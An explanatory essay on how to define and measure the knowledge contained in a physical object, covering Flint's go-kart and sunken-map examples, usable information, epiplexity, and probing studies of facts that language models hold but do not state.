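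His test is to "kidnap" the system. A go-kart with a camera approaches a right turn and plans its steering. We freeze the world, swap the right turn for a left turn, and let the go-kart continue. Because it has partly committed to turning right, it takes the left turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along. If R(a,b) is how well a system performs in environment b after preparing in environment a, its knowledge of a is

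average over b of [R(b,b) − R(a,b)]

Suppose this go-kart normally takes 6 seconds to get round a left turn, but 9 seconds after the swap. Its loss is 3 seconds. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its course a little and carries on. It takes 12 seconds with or without the swap, so its loss is zero. Adding a hard drive that stores every sensor reading leaves the loss at zero, because the steering never uses the recordings. The test therefore gives the right result for the data recorder, which was a counterexample to the definition based on digital abstraction layers.

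The test has other weaknesses. Someone must decide what counts as good performance, and Flint's rule that a definition may refer only to physics does not settle that. The test also counts changes that involve no model. For example, a go-kart whose tyres have worn down on one side after hours of right turns will handle a left turn badly. The test can also miss learning. If a go-kart has learned how its own brakes respond, swapping the turn won't reveal this, because what it learned applies on every track.

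Flint's own counterexample is a sailing ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coastline. The ship sinks before anyone uses the map, so no action ever depends on it and it doesn't count as knowledge under the test. Yet anyone who had gone aboard would have seen an accurate map taking shape. One commenter saw no problem, because the ship had been acquiring information and the knowledge was then lost. Flint replied that under this definition the ship never had any knowledge to lose. Nor would a robot vacuum cleaner have knowledge if it had modelled human psychology but not yet acted on the model, which is the kind of case he most wants to detect.

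Another reader pointed out that the argument for the map also works for the recorder. Someone could have removed the go-kart's hard drive and examined the recordings, just as someone could have boarded the ship and read the map. So both contain knowledge or neither does, unless they differ in some other way. The reader suggested that they differ in how much computation it takes to use them. The map already shows the shape of the coast, while someone would have to work out the shape of the track from the sensor data.

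One way to save the action-based approach is to ask what an object would allow someone to do. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, described such a model in a comment on Flint's post. A medieval smith who cannot tell two kinds of iron apart has to treat them alike. A note with a different symbol for each kind would allow him to treat them differently, whether or not he does. By this standard, the map contains knowledge before the ship sinks, but so does the recorder if someone has unlimited time to study it.

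### Limits on effort

Computation came up again in the comments on the last post of the sequence, where Lorenzo proposed measuring the knowledge in an object by the number of yes-or-no questions that an observer new to a subject could confidently answer by examining the object. He limited the observer's effort to exclude rocks, since a rock may contain the answers but extracting them is far too hard.

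Flint thought the limit on effort was "really spot on". He compared four sources of knowledge about chemistry:

1. a textbook
2. the journal papers from which one could work out everything in the textbook
3. the raw experimental data behind the papers
4. the apparatus and materials, with which one could repeat the experiments

Flint thought that each step down the list lets someone answer more questions, but with more effort. One can also use the apparatus to answer many questions that hardly matter, such as how far apart two objects are. Someone who wants to make a particular molecule needs to know which reactions to perform, and can find that most easily in the textbook. Flint asked how to define effort, and how to measure the usefulness or generality of a question. Lorenzo had noticed a related problem with counting questions. One can ask whether an apple weighs less than 10 kg, less than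 10.1 kg and so on forever, so the count means little until the questions are grouped.

Another commenter suggested that knowledge often exists as "a sort of crystallized computation". For example, the writers of a textbook have already done work that the reader would otherwise have to do. They added that a system that does a lot of computation and stores the results may be accumulating knowledge. Such computation would be weak evidence of knowledge on its own, since a computer could scramble a random number a billion times and store the result. Reproducing that result would take a lot of work, but nobody would learn anything from it.

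Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, tried to make the idea precise with Kolmogorov complexity. Under this proposal, the knowledge of a fact x in an object r is K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read r. Thompson soon withdrew the proposal because it measures a program's length but not its running time. For example, a program of a few lines can find a number's prime factors by trying every possibility, though it may take centuries to run. By this measure, the product therefore contains almost as much knowledge of the factors as the factors themselves do.

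### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the observer's limits into the definition of information. Let V be the set of prediction methods available to the observer. For each method f in V, f[x](y) is the probability that f assigns to the value y after seeing x. The remaining uncertainty about Y is the lowest average that any of these methods can achieve:

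H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[x](y))

If H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when the observer sees nothing, the usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing can increase usable information. Suppose a computer stores both the encrypted bit and the key bit of a one-time pad. An observer who can read only one memory cell learns nothing about the message from either bit, so the usable information is 0 bits. If the computer compares the two bits and writes the message in a third cell, the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information between the memory and the message is 1 bit throughout.

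Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, a cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring. With the public numbers 3,233 and 17, the message 65 encrypts to 2,790. Anyone can do this calculation, but the practical way to reverse it is to use the factors of 3,233, which are 53 and 61. A text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with anything we might predict from the text. But a program that analyses ordinary language can use only the readable version, so decryption raises the usable information from almost zero.

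This also gives a better answer for the computer that photographed an object in one of 16 places, among 100 lights. Suppose the image has one memory cell for each place, showing whether the object is there, and a robot arm can read only four cells. Four cells of the image provide an average of about 1.3 bits about the object's place. If the computer works out the place and stores it in four other cells, the arm gets all 4 bits. A program that stored the states of four lights instead would provide no information about the place, and the measure specifies what the information has to be about.

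Usable information is no better than mutual information at measuring knowledge of facts that never vary. Xu and colleagues require that any prediction the observer can make after seeing X can also be made without X. An observer who can state a law of nature after reading it in a textbook must therefore be able to state it without the textbook, so the textbook provides 0 bits about the law.

The time limit is also a problem, because for any RSA key there is a fast decryption program with the factors built in, even if nobody has found it. If V contains every fast program, it contains that one, and the encrypted messages count as usable. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the measure limits the time needed to apply a prediction method but not the time needed to find it.

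### Epiplexity

Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can learn from data. They consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X and run within a time limit T. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X))

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of P* is the epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the observer. A long series of coin tosses has a lot of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. A sequence that alternates endlessly between 0 and 1 has little of either.

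Epiplexity separates a random string from a description of the laws of physics, which Flint had found hard to do. When Chris Leong suggested using Kolmogorov complexity, Flint replied that both would score highly. He wanted to know what it is about the laws that gives power to an agent who receives them. Epiplexity gives the random string a low score, but it doesn't measure power.

Deterministic computation can create epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of running simple cellular automata, one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life, for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells. The three rules they used are about equally simple. Under rule 15 the models soon learned to predict the result, and there was little epiplexity or randomness. Under rule 30 they made no progress, so the result was all randomness to them. Under rule 54 they kept improving slowly,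 which indicates high epiplexity. In the Game of Life, an observer with plenty of time can apply the rule directly, but one with less time has to learn the recurring patterns and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that Life meets their formal definition of this effect.

They also compared text, chess games and small images. The images had the most information in total but the least epiplexity. Over 99% of their information was random detail, such as exact pixel values. If this holds for other camera data, a recorder could store a vast number of bits and still contain fairly little to learn.

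Still, epiplexity describes what someone could learn from data, not what a machine has learned. A recording has the same epiplexity whether or not anyone builds a model from it. A variant in which the program can read a fixed string, such as a chemistry textbook, might match knowledge more closely. A program that can read the textbook needs to contain less chemistry itself, so it can describe experimental results in fewer bits. One could score the textbook by the number of bits it saves, and this score could be positive even though the laws of chemistry never vary.

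Nobody has calculated either measure for Flint's examples, but rough answers are possible for a human reader with a day to spare:

| Object | Usable information | Epiplexity of the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Rock orbiting the Earth | Almost none about human affairs, since the imprints are too hard to decode | Very little, since the imprints look like noise |
| Data recorder | Some, and more if the reader has longer | Perhaps a lot, but a small share of the file |
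| Chemistry textbook | None about fixed laws, but a lot about particular reactions if the reader's methods do not already include the answers | High |
| Sunken map | The same as before the ship sank | The same as before the ship sank |

The map's score stays the same because neither measure depends on whether anyone can reach it. Thompson had argued for treating access separately in this way. Getting a map out of a locked safe is a different problem from having to compute one from sensor readings.

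### Whether there must be a reader

All these figures depend on the choice of observer, but Flint had wanted a fact about the object itself. An observer with enough time and skill could use the recorder as easily as the textbook, and perhaps the rock too.

Flint returned to this question in an essay he posted soon after the sequence. This time the alien artifact explains how to build spaceships. It begins with pictures of simple concepts, uses these to explain how to read a more finely printed section, and continues in this way until it reaches the full theory. Flint compares it with a recorder that has drifted through space collecting enough data for a sufficiently intelligent mind to derive the same theory. Both are inert, so neither can make a prediction by itself, and the recorder probably corresponds to the world in more detail. Flint objects that defining knowledge relative to a reader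 doesn't distinguish the two, because humans could probably decode the recorder eventually, and it would then be knowledge for us too. He also asks whether there is really no objective difference between an accurate account of a battle and a book of careless stories about it.

Leong and Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought dependence on a reader was unavoidable. Leong said that particles represent something only within an interpretative frame, and that in practice what matters is which frames exist in the surroundings. Someone who tries many codes on a message is testing such frames. One could also look for the simplest frame under which an object represents certain facts. In a comment on Flint's later post, Steiner explained the sunken map by saying that we expect somebody to be able to read maps, so we call them knowledge before anyone reads them. He thought one could try to predict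 this from the atoms' positions, but would get strange results without modelling who might read the map.

Leong and Steiner seem to be right that the account has to refer to a reader at some point, but this is less of a problem for Flint than he suggests. Solubility depends on the solvent, since salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and it is still a physical fact. Similarly, once we fix an observer's methods and time limit, the usable information in an object is not a matter of opinion. The artifact differs from the recorder in that a much wider range of observers can use it, and with much less work. The two books about the battle differ in accuracy, which any competent reader could check against other evidence.

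For the vacuum cleaner, a natural observer is the part of the machine that plans its actions. That part would get little usable information from videos of people but might get a lot from a model of their psychology. But someone must first find the planning part, and Flint did not want to assume that a system contains an agent.

### Tests on language models

Researchers can now run a version of this test on language models, programs trained to predict text. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models contain more facts than they express. They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and counting how often the correct answer ranked higher. One set of rankings used the probabilities in the model's output. Another used a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise correct answers from the model's internal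 activity.

They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. On average, the probe found 40% more knowledge than the best method based on outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. When they asked Gemma who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, ranking answers by the probability of generating them put 3 of 8 pairs in the right order, while the probe ranked all 8 correctly. In 9% of the questions, the probe put the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

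The probe is an observer in the sense of Xu and colleagues. Its simplicity matters because a powerful enough probe could compute an answer that the model had not, much as a superintelligence might learn chemistry from a rock. The probe also needs examples with known answers, so it can test for a particular kind of knowledge but would not reveal kinds that its users had not thought of.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, define what a model knows in terms of usable information. They gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time. A probe scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion above a randomly chosen invalid one 96% of the time. But the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time, and moving the threshold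 between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. Most of the apparently hidden knowledge was already in the output. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe beat the output scores by less than one percentage point.

Some of the probe's success also had little to do with logic. With the premises removed, a probe still scored 82%, since many of the false conclusions sounded implausible. Villuri and colleagues show how easily a probe can exaggerate a model's hidden knowledge, but they do not refute *Inside-Out*, which tested recall of facts and also compared its probe with output probabilities. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) gives another reason for caution: across five datasets, probes that predicted whether a model would answer correctly were barely more accurate when they read that model's own activity than when they read a strong outside model's.

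The same caution applies to *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which reports a gap of 53 percentage points between what a general-purpose language model knows about medical cases and what it does. A probe distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's answers identified 45.1% of the dangers. The difference between these figures means little, because the first measures how well the probe ranks cases and the second is a detection rate that depends on the model's threshold for flagging a danger.

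Newer studies vary how much computation a model does before it answers. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that letting models write out their reasoning helped them produce facts that they otherwise almost never could, even when the question needed no reasoning steps. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation, regardless of what the models wrote. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that leading models had stored but could not state directly, and only 5–15% of those they had not stored. A test that allowed only immediate answers would have missed the 10–20% of facts that were accessible only through reasoning.
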